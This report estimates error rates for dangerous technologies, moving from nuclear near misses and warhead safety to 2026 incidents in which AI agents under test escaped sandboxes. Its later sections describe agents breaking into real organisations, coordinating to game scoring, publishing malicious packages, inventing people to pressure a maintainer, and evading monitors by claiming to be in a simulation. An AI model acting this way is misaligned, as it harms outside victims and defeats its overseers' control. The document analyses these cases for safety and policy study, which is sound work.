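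No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the observed rate of accidental nuclear war is zero, and researchers study near misses instead. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the London research institute Chatham House, describes 13 cases between 1962 and 2002. In 1979 a training tape made American warning computers show a Soviet attack. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the system was malfunctioning. In 1995 Russian commanders briefly took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible attack. The list also includes crises in which leaders might have used the weapons deliberately, such as the fighting between India and Pakistan in 1999.

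Chatham House concluded that the risk had been higher than most people realised and that individuals had repeatedly prevented disaster by using their own judgement, sometimes against their instructions. To turn the list of cases into a probability, we also need the chance that each would have escalated, which we will suppose was the same for all of them.

| Chance that each case led to nuclear use | Chance of nuclear use in at least one of 13 |
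|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 75% |

All three rows are consistent with the fact that no nuclear use followed. Even if each of the 13 cases had carried a 20% chance of nuclear use, there would still have been about a one in 18 chance that none led to it. The number of close calls therefore means little without an estimate of how close each one was.

Petrov's case shows how such an estimate works. For a war to follow, an officer in his position had to report a real attack, his superiors had to believe it, and Soviet leaders had to order a launch before radar showed that no missiles were coming. If the chances of these steps were 50%, 20% and 10%, the chance of war was 1%. Higher guesses of 80%, 50% and 25% give 10%, and lower ones of 30%, 5% and 5% give less than 0.1%. Historians could defend any of these estimates because the available evidence doesn't show what other people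 would have done.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses fault trees to model how a false warning could lead to a launch. It assumes that warnings arrive at random at some average rate. The main inputs are the rate of serious false warnings, the share of time that the two countries spend in crisis, and the chance that leaders would respond to a warning by launching. The information about warnings comes from published American records from the late 1970s and early 1980s. There were no data on mistaken launches, so the paper uses wide ranges for the chance that leaders would launch.

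A simplified version with invented inputs shows why crises matter. Say a serious false warning reaches leaders once every five years, and the countries are in crisis 5% of the time. If leaders would launch on 10% of warnings in a crisis and 0.1% at other times, the annual probability of war is

0.2 × (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0012,

or about 0.12%. Crises take up a twentieth of the time but account for more than 80% of the risk.

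The published model put the average annual probability of such a war at roughly 2% if leaders might launch at any time and 1% if they would launch only in a crisis. Both uncertainty ranges spanned more than a factor of 100. At 2% a year, the chance of avoiding such a war for 60 years is about 30%, so the peaceful record is consistent with even the higher average but doesn't confirm it. Most of the uncertainty comes from the launch decision, which nobody has observed.

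### What a near miss is evidence of

People who agree on what happened in a near miss often disagree about whether it proves that disaster was close or that the safeguards worked. Jones describes two theories of accidents that roughly match these positions. According to normal accident theory, complex systems with tightly interdependent parts will inevitably fail in ways nobody can predict. According to high reliability theory, a well-designed organisation obsessed with safety can prevent accidents.

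We can resolve part of the disagreement by asking what stopped each event from becoming a disaster. When outside power fails and a backup generator starts, the plant has worked as designed. The O-rings survived erosion they were not designed to withstand, so their survival was a warning. When a B-52 carrying nuclear missiles caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, in 1980, the weapons were protected by luck rather than by a safeguard, because the wind happened to blow the flames away from them.

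How close a near miss came to catastrophe also depends on how many safeguards still worked. In 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch in one of the bombs was all that prevented a full nuclear explosion. If such a switch fails one time in 100, the accident had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe. The failure of the other devices is a reason to suspect a higher rate, because they had presumably seemed reliable too.

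Near misses are most useful where accidents also occur. If an airline records 1,000 cases of a certain fault and two of them end in crashes, the chance that the fault leads to a crash is about 0.2%. The record for nuclear forces gives only an upper bound. The United States had at least 31 major accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968, and none produced a nuclear explosion, so the 95% upper bound on the chance of a nuclear explosion is about 9% per accident. The bound for complete weapons is higher, because some of the bombs in the early accidents did not contain their nuclear cores.

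A rising number of near misses can also mislead because, as with car defects and retracted papers, it may only reflect better reporting.

### The campaign for safer warheads

The accidents with nuclear weapons led to a long dispute within the American government, where officials first resisted a warning and later accepted it. After a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968, Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, set up a group to study how weapons behave in fires and crashes. Its engineers burned, crushed and baked components, and found that heat could make a circuit board conduct electricity where it should have insulated, which might send power to the detonators.

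By 1972 they had a solution with three parts. A weapon would arm only on receiving a signal unlike anything that occurs in nature. Physical barriers would keep stray electricity away from the detonators. Essential components would be designed to fail in extreme conditions before the barriers did, leaving the bomb unable to explode.

Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973. He read the accident reports and concluded that the country was "living on borrowed time". He and his superior, Glenn Fowler, wanted to modify or retire many of the weapons already in service. Colleagues objected that this would imply Sandia had made mistakes, that newer weapons would replace the old ones anyway, and that the money would be better spent on research. In 1974 Fowler warned the government in a letter. Don Cotter, an official who had once worked at Sandia, was offended and said,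 "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

New bombs with the safety features entered service from 1976, but older ones stayed on alert. Between 1975 and 1990 the engineers showed their burned circuit boards to more than 5,000 officials and military officers, who were often sympathetic but did little. That changed after Peurifoy briefed Senator John Glenn in 1989 and Glenn took the matter to the energy secretary. In 1990, after newspapers reported the problem, the defence secretary took off alert one of the most worrying weapons, a short-range missile carried by bombers. That December, three physicists advising Congress, led by Drell, recommended the safety features for the whole stockpile.

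No warhead exploded by accident in the sixteen years between the letter and the panel's report, so anyone judging only by outcomes would find no error. Accident statistics leave out this kind of missed danger. The decision process was still at fault, because officials kept dangerous weapons on alert for years after their own engineers had explained the danger and offered a remedy.

Some resistance was understandable, because officers worried that safety devices would make weapons slower or less dependable in a war, and a failed deterrent would also have been dangerous. The engineers' tests showed that an accidental explosion was possible, but not how probable it was. The case is well known partly because the engineers eventually won. Campaigns that were mistaken, or that were right but failed, have left fewer records, so we can't estimate from this case how often resisted warnings are correct.

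### Incidents that nobody can count

Lists of nuclear incidents depend heavily on which governments have released their files. The United States has declassified many documents, and journalists and former officials have published others, so American accidents are probably overrepresented. The Soviet Union did not publicly admit until 1989 that a tank of nuclear waste had exploded near Kyshtym in 1957. Much less is known about the weapons of China, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

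Secrecy can bias an estimate in either direction. Hidden near misses make the known total too low. But if governments mainly hide minor incidents, the public ones will be more dangerous than average, and applying their chance of escalation to every incident would exaggerate the risk. Predictions can be missing from the record too. Because NASA stopped its Apollo risk analysis, shuttle designers had no series of forecasts to compare with results.

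Historians may eventually recover some of these records. They could never recover the record of an event that left nobody to study it.

### The anthropic shadow

In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this form of observation selection makes the past look safer than it was. They discuss natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, but the argument applies to any event that could leave no observers.

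Let P be the chance that a certain catastrophe would have happened by now, and Q the chance that observers would exist today if it had. If it had not happened, assume that observers would certainly exist. Then the chance that today's observers find the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the result is about 9%. Observers who judged by their own past would usually conclude that such disasters were rare, although they happen half the time. As Q approaches zero, the catastrophe disappears from the observable record, however common it is. The "shadow" is this missing part of history, which nobody could survive to observe.

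In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes the conclusion. He accepts that we could never discover a catastrophe that had killed everyone, but denies that this biases estimates from the historical record the way studying only successful companies biases estimates of how often businesses fail.

Suppose we at first think the total risk of extinction over the past century was equally likely to have been 1% or 99%. Our existence was not guaranteed, so our survival is evidence about which is right. Survival had a 99% chance under the first hypothesis and a 1% chance under the second, so the low risk is now 99 times as likely as the high one. Someone who treats our existence as given would keep the odds even, because on that view we were bound to observe survival in either case.

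The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad supports that reasoning. Fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner, and they all miss. He could not have observed any other result, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Similarly, survival seems to be evidence that the risk was low. The mathematics of the anthropic shadow correctly describes what surviving observers will see on average, but it doesn't follow that they should ignore their survival. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence.

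The dispute matters less for the records in this section. Engineers, regulators and reporters survived the shuttle and reactor accidents, so Q was essentially 100%. Many people would probably survive a nuclear war, and some of them could record it. If P is 50% and Q is 90%, today's observers would have a 47% chance of finding such a war in their past, so the selection effect would lower the apparent risk by only three percentage points. Witnesses survive near misses, and the harder problem is still to estimate how likely each one was to become something worse.

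## What the record of AI developers shows so far

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in to its systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out a task over many steps) that OpenAI had been testing. Over the next few weeks Anthropic, Meta and a British government institute reported that models being tested had also targeted real systems.

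Most of these incidents happened during tests of hacking ability. In these tests, a tester gives the agent a puzzle, such as finding a hidden piece of data on a practice network. The tester switches off the filters that block dangerous requests in the public product, to measure everything the model can do. Such a test is safe only if the practice network is closed off from the real world, or if someone is watching closely enough to step in. People have to judge whether the test is contained, and they can be wrong about that in the same way they can be wrong about a reactor or a rocket seal.

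### Misjudged containment

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents ran with reduced safeguards, mostly on a powerful model used only for research. They got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), used an unauthorised message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours and spent days trying to make the scoring system accept it.

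CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

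The belief that the sandboxes would hold was false, but the missed warnings are better evidence of a poor process than the break-in is. In November, California sued OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", a claim that no court has yet tested. OpenAI told NPR (*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026) that the state was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The state and OpenAI could both be right, since a problem can be both common and foreseeable.

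OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations. The instructions for each test stated that the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the tests, had left the connection open. In four runs a model attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another run a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the third case the model stopped after concluding in its written reasoning that the target was real.

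Anthropic at first described the incidents as operational failures more than failures of alignment, the tendency of a model to act as its developer intends. In a later assessment, it withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. When researchers reran the software-package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also said its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. A register of decisions would therefore need at least two entries for the episode, one for the open connection and one for the checks that missed the model's recklessness.

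Meta's case is less well documented. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) links incidents at all three companies to one testing vendor. If a single mistake by the vendor affected all three, counting by company would count it three times. The evidence on Google is weaker still. *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data* (Daily Caller News Foundation) reports that someone used Google's Gemini agents in an unsanctioned attempt to hack a nonprofit. This may have been misuse by a person rather than a failure of containment.

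| Case | Decision or assumption | What proved wrong | Harm | Number of comparable uneventful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July | Sandboxes would keep agents off the internet | Agents got out, and staff missed earlier signs | Break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face, where agents opened five datasets | Unknown |
| Anthropic, January to July | A supplier's tests had no internet access | The connection was open | Break-ins at several organisations, with data taken | Partly known |
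| UK AI Security Institute, July | Open internet access was an acceptable risk | Agents targeted real people and organisations | None found beyond limited effects | 112 of 122 runs |
| Meta, reported in August | A supplier's tests would stay contained | Meta's systems entered places they should not have | Unclear | Unknown |
| OpenAI, 20 September (alleged) | New security measures would hold | An agent reached an outside chatbot, and the run continued for two hours | Unclear | Unknown |
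| Google, reported in November | Unclear | Gemini agents took part in an attempted hack | Unclear | Unknown |

In each of the first five rows, people trusted a barrier more than they should have. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* also lists alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation, a public code repository and Australian government websites. None of the cases came close to a global catastrophe. As with older near misses, how much we can learn from them about larger dangers depends on what stopped them. In the British tests, a volunteer stopped the most serious attempt by refusing to approve suspicious code.

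### Ten test runs in 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the government. Its *Incident Report* gives both the number of failures and the number of attempts, which is rare in this record. The report covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise, shared among seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations outside the test, and AISI identified 19 such actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

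The actions occurred in ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and equally risky, the 95% interval would be 4.0% to 14.6%. But the risk depended heavily on the model. AISI attributes two of the actions to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the other nine of the ten runs must have used Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
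|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 8% therefore depends on how AISI divided its runs among the models. If it had used Mythos 5 for all 122 runs and the model had behaved the same way, about 26 would have gone wrong. The interval for Mythos 5 alone is about 10% to 36%.

The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found the messages and followed the instructions. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity. If every pair of runs had a correlation of even 0.05, the 122 runs would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones, and all of these intervals would be too narrow.

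### Why 8% is not a deployment rate

AISI had deliberately made misbehaviour easier by allowing access to the open internet and turning off the developers' filters against hacking. Nobody could buy the models in that form. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the puzzle had no permitted solution, which probably pushed the agents towards forbidden ones. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

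In Anthropic's results, the rate depends heavily on the test. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with 21% of the AISI runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic also found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. That suggests a lower rate in ordinary use, but it is harder to show that the filters will stop attacks their designers don't already know about.

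In August AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. By late November there were reports of milder trouble with agents in everyday use. The Daily Caller News Foundation, citing Reuters, reported that Meta employees had complained that the company's Muse agent read private messages without permission. Meta called these isolated incidents. A security firm found that two of xAI's agents tried to get into staff accounts 31 times in five days and failed each time. Calculating a rate from either report would require knowing how many agents were in use and for how long.

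The 8% is also not an error rate for human decisions, because a single decision to allow open internet access covered all 122 runs. That decision would have been the same if every agent had stayed within the rules. AISI says it had accepted the risk for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. To estimate how often AISI misjudges containment, we would need to know how many tests it approved and how many of those approvals were unsound. The rate per approval could be much lower than 8%, since AISI says all its other evaluations already had tighter network controls, although the single approval behind this exercise was wrong.

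### Counts without a denominator

Even when a company publishes a total, the apparent error rate depends on which records it counts. Anthropic's July review found six runs with break-ins among 141,006 in which the model might have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. The review had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident from January, which brought the count to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious, which put the apparent rate at about one in 69 million. The rate fell by a factor of nearly 3,000, mainly because the new total included huge numbers of records that had nothing to do with hacking.

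Neither figure measures how dangerous it is to leave a connection open by mistake. That would require the number of runs in which the internet was reachable and nobody knew. The count of seven may also be incomplete. Software flagged 9.2 million of the transcripts, and Anthropic used Claude to review them. That search found all four incidents that were already known, but in a separate experiment some of Anthropic's monitoring tools missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation.

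California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK reports that only 27 such incidents were public when the state sued. An agent can get out of a sandbox without breaking into anything, so these incidents were not necessarily successful attacks. The significance of the higher figure also depends on the number of tests, since 80 losses of control would be 0.8% of 10,000 tests but 0.0008% of ten million.

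If OpenAI is right that every major lab has had this problem, the rate per company is 100%. That figure would be accurate but almost useless, because it would be the same whether each company had failed once or a thousand times.

The number of known incidents also depends on who looks for them. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach in July had detected theirs. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might not have searched, and its January and April incidents could have stayed hidden.

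Public registers of AI incidents inherit these gaps. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a register entry with an AI-written summary, attributes the break-ins to the misconfigured tests. Anthropic gave much the same explanation in July but later concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault. Registers like this are useful for finding cases, but an entry can preserve an early explanation that the developer has since revised. The registers also leave out uneventful tests.

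### Pauses and a withheld release

The record should also include the companies' cautious decisions, even though nothing visible came of them. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, and Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had also stopped all its hacking tests on the day its search found the first suspicious transcripts. It used the pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. OpenAI kept many tasks involving its Astra models on hold until they met stricter security requirements.

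Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. By November there were reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was running late, though Inc. Russia notes that OpenAI had not confirmed any link between the delay and the security incidents.

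It is too early to say whether any of these decisions was a false alarm. The incidents strongly support the judgement that the existing sandboxes and monitoring were inadequate. But a pause can also rest on the judgement that more training under those conditions would have caused serious harm, and nobody can check this directly because the training stopped and later resumed under different conditions.

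California alleges that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security. It says the company detected the escape within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and human reviewers did not intervene for two hours. If that account is accurate, the danger that prompted the August pause remained, and the repairs had left a gap. This is limited evidence, and it doesn't show that the pause was too short or that continuing through August would have led to anything worse.

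GPT-6.1 Astra has no record of public use, but outside testers could run it in a well-isolated copy of its intended setting and count how often it exceeded its authority. Anthropic paused only some training environments, which might allow a rougher comparison. Researchers could look for reckless behaviour in the logs of the environments that kept running, though the company presumably paused the riskiest ones first. Even good results would not show whether the pause was worth its drawbacks, such as postponed products and lost time against competitors.

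### Who decides what outsiders learn

Most of the evidence so far comes from the companies or from investigators they invited in. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on a total of six days' work at OpenAI by two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The investigators reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they marked. But according to Fortune (2026), the company had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The weeks when staff missed the warning signs matter most for judging human decisions, and they fell outside that period.

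The Decoder reports that METR wants later investigations to go further, with independent researchers establishing which safeguards were active, whether particular training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. Its agreement with Anthropic on the four break-ins is already broader, giving it access for an initial eight weeks to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

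An AI developer can give outside reviewers access to evidence and still prevent them from publishing it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's account of its own risks. The company could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In November, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to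 go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

That is a serious reason to withhold research methods, but a much weaker one to withhold the number of tests a company ran, how many had working isolation and how many went wrong. Calculating an error rate requires those totals, and they would give competitors little help.

OpenAI announced a pilot programme in November that gives METR and three other organisations access to experimental models, training data and monitoring systems. One of the four, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons. The White House arranged an agreement on responsible development with the major companies, but it is not binding.

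California, by contrast, did not need an invitation to investigate. Its lawsuit, rather than a company report, made public the figure of more than 80 incidents. Neither side is neutral about this number, since a higher count helps the state's case against OpenAI. If the case goes to trial, the court may have to decide what counts as losing control of an agent, and OpenAI may have to show how many tests it ran.

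## Whether past error rates apply to frontier AI

AI companies have not published enough about their tests and decisions for outsiders to calculate an error rate. Outsiders could instead borrow a rate from older industries, using an argument with three premises.

1. Developers of earlier dangerous technologies made serious errors at some rate.
2. AI developers work under the conditions that produced those errors.
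3. Some errors in AI development could be catastrophic and impossible to reverse.

If all three premises are true, the past rate is a reasonable starting estimate of how often AI developers will err, and the possible consequences make that estimate worth taking seriously. The third premise does not affect the estimate. Someone could think that AI developers misjudge danger as often as reactor designers did, but that their mistakes will never do more than local damage.

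The first premise is true but doesn't specify a rate. Rates for new drugs alone ranged from one in 75 to one in three, depending on what counted as an error. NASA's shuttle managers were much further off than the analysts who predicted reactor accidents. Anyone who applies a past rate to AI has to choose among such figures based on which industry's conditions AI most resembles.

The second premise is harder to check because most studies of disasters leave out organisations that avoided them. One approach is to identify conditions that plausibly make errors more or less common, then assess how far each applies to AI developers.

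### Theory and testing

A well-established theory helps developers notice mistakes, although it doesn't prevent them all. When Bethe worked out that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere, he could rely on known physics and compare his answer with the stars. The designers of the bomb tested at Castle Bravo also understood fusion, but they left out a reaction. Nielsen (2026) opens *Which Future?*, a talk on the risks of superintelligence, with this test. AI researchers have less theory to rely on than Bethe or the bomb's designers had. They know how training adjusts a model, but they can't derive from this how the finished model will behave.

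In December 2025 MIRI, a research institute that opposes building superintelligence, published a review of AI development by an engineer who had assessed risks at ExxonMobil. Refinery engineers usually have years or decades of failure data and detailed causal models of their equipment. They can therefore estimate how often a valve will stick and what would happen if it stuck during a fire. AI companies have benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI model can do. The engineer considers it nearly impossible to predict an AI model's abilities before the company develops it.

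The engineer then places AI on a risk matrix, a chart that sorts hazards by likelihood and consequence. Well-run American oil companies routinely accept, very roughly, no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a single hazard will kill someone. For AI, the engineer takes human extinction as the worst credible outcome and uses the median estimate of 5–10% from a survey of AI researchers. Even 5% is about 17,000 times Compton's limit of three in a million. The engineer roughly guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and a huge investment in safety research by another factor of 10. The remaining risk would still be 17 to 170 times Compton's limit.

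This comparison is weaker than the point about missing data. As the engineer acknowledges, the survey figure covers a whole field rather than one project in one year. It also summarises opinions, which a refinery would be unlikely to accept as evidence of a valve's failure rate. Without data and causal models, AI companies can't demonstrate that their systems are safe, but critics can't easily show how dangerous the systems are either. In a mature industry, a company facing that uncertainty would not begin an operation until it could guarantee safety with enough confidence.

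The MIRI review also distinguishes evident failures, which operators notice in normal use, from hidden ones. A driver soon notices a flat tyre but may not discover a flat spare until an emergency. Training could turn evident AI failures into hidden ones. If researchers give a model a chance to deceive them in a staged test, then train it until it passes, it may learn either to be honest or to recognise tests. Older technologies also had hidden faults, such as the boron in German graphite, but a reactor doesn't run differently when inspected.

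On the other hand, testers can copy an AI model and rerun it cheaply. AISI ran its hacking exercise 122 times, almost as many times as NASA flew the shuttle in thirty years. Frequent testing could lower the error rate if the tests resemble real use and stay contained, but several tests in 2026 did not.

### Speed, competition and the number of developers

Haste seems to make safety estimates less reliable, so Benjamin and colleagues recommended their largest margins for projects under extreme time pressure. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* warns that people increasingly make decisions about frontier AI under time pressure. They also use AI to write safety documents, which can look coherent even if nobody who signed them understands the system.

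AI companies also replace their models within months. NASA flew the same basic shuttle for decades, so it could fix faults that earlier flights had revealed. If an AI company's next model behaves differently, some of what the company learned from the last one may no longer apply. New rockets raise a similar problem, and they fail most often in their first few launches.

Competition has made many industries less careful. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and clothing factories as examples. Companies cut corners because other people bore much of the harm, and they stopped competing this way when regulation made them pay for it. Caution can also help a company compete. Waymo was the most careful developer of self-driving cars and became the leader in safety. Cruise moved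 faster, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, partly because of its safety failures.

Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample. Researchers can rarely prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm, so companies have had less reason to be careful. Frontier AI resembles both industries in some ways. Investigators traced the 2026 break-ins to particular companies, but some victims had not noticed them. Competition also does not determine every decision, since OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training that year.

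When more developers make decisions, there are more chances for one of them to cause a disaster. If each of ten companies has an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10%. But separate teams can correct each other, as the British and American bomb teams did. Only a few companies build frontier models, and three of them reportedly used the same testing vendor. They may therefore be less likely to catch each other's mistakes than fully independent teams.

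### Secrecy and outside review

Wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Secrecy may also have contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), an essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), says without citing a source that at least two people had described in classified reports how that type of reactor could explode. By this account, officials considered a technical fix too expensive and relied on a rule in the operating manual, but the control room did not display the value that operators needed to follow it.

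AI companies are less secretive than weapons programmes were. The Soviet Union took 32 years to admit the explosion near Kyshtym, while OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their break-ins within weeks of discovering them. But the companies control most of what outsiders learn, including how many tests the companies run.

Price pointed out in 2023 that before the *Challenger* launch NASA had institutions with the authority to assess the engineers' warnings, although they failed, whereas AI did not yet have any. By late 2026 a British government institute was testing frontier models and several nonprofits were investigating the companies, but the nonprofits depended on the companies for access. A drug regulator, by contrast, can demand data and refuse approval. Even independent reviewers can miss an error if they share the developers' assumptions, as probably happened with the Large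 Hadron Collider's magnets.

None of these comparisons shows how much higher or lower the error rate should be for AI. AI developers work in haste, with weak theory, and often build new models, which suggests that the early records of rockets and reactors are a better guide than the later ones. The main reason to expect AI developers to do better than those early records is that they can test their systems cheaply and repeatedly.

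### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor do not need to assume that AI developers make few mistakes. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades because companies have to turn new methods into products and people have to change how they work. Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners redesigned their buildings to take advantage of it. Safety concerns slow adoption further in dangerous uses. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only as the cars became safer.

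Slow adoption gives people time to find errors while the harm is still limited. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had looked accurate in the company's own tests, where one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. Narayanan and Kapoor think early use would also expose a system that took its instructions too literally. If a robot told to get paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before giving it control of anything important.

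They also want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and keep functioning. Email filters, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one widely used model could then affect all its users. Computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many people used Microsoft Windows.

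The 2026 incidents support part of this view. A volunteer stopped the most serious attempt in the British tests, and none of the break-ins caused widespread harm. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect risks to arise mainly when people deploy AI, and these agents attacked real organisations during tests, which slow adoption can't prevent. Slow adoption also offers little protection against a system that behaves well in minor tasks and badly in major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to detect it.

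Their essay leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry are most like those of the bomb programmes. It also describes what they consider the median outcome, and a median forecast can be right even if there is a 10% chance of something far worse. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had an estimated 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the question. Even so, the 2% estimate was a good reason to keep measuring. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. He suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to humanity.

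### Whether developers get a second try

Developers of earlier technologies could usually learn from a disaster, as engineers did when they redesigned reactor control rooms after Three Mile Island. Yudkowsky argues that developers of superintelligence may not have that chance. He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems, but he expects the first system capable of killing everyone to differ from anything they have tested, and a serious mistake with it would leave nobody to correct it. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he wrote that none of the difficulties he described would be impossible to solve with a century and unlimited retries.

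Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with two space probes. In November 1982, NASA sent new battery software to Viking 1, which had worked on Mars for six years. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact. The designers had planned for remote repairs, but this error disabled the equipment that received them. NASA lost contact with Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to orbit Mars. Most likely, fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had long experience with space probes, but its tests on Earth could not reproduce the flight exactly.

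A commenter objects that NASA could have caught the Viking error by taking more care on Earth. That may be true, but many errors in the historical record were preventable, and the Viking case still shows how an ordinary mistake can become permanent.

Other commenters quote earlier replies from two AI safety researchers. Paul Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often confuses having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Sam Marks suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to study the problem. Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he never denied the value of experiments, and that the question is whether developers will learn enough from them.

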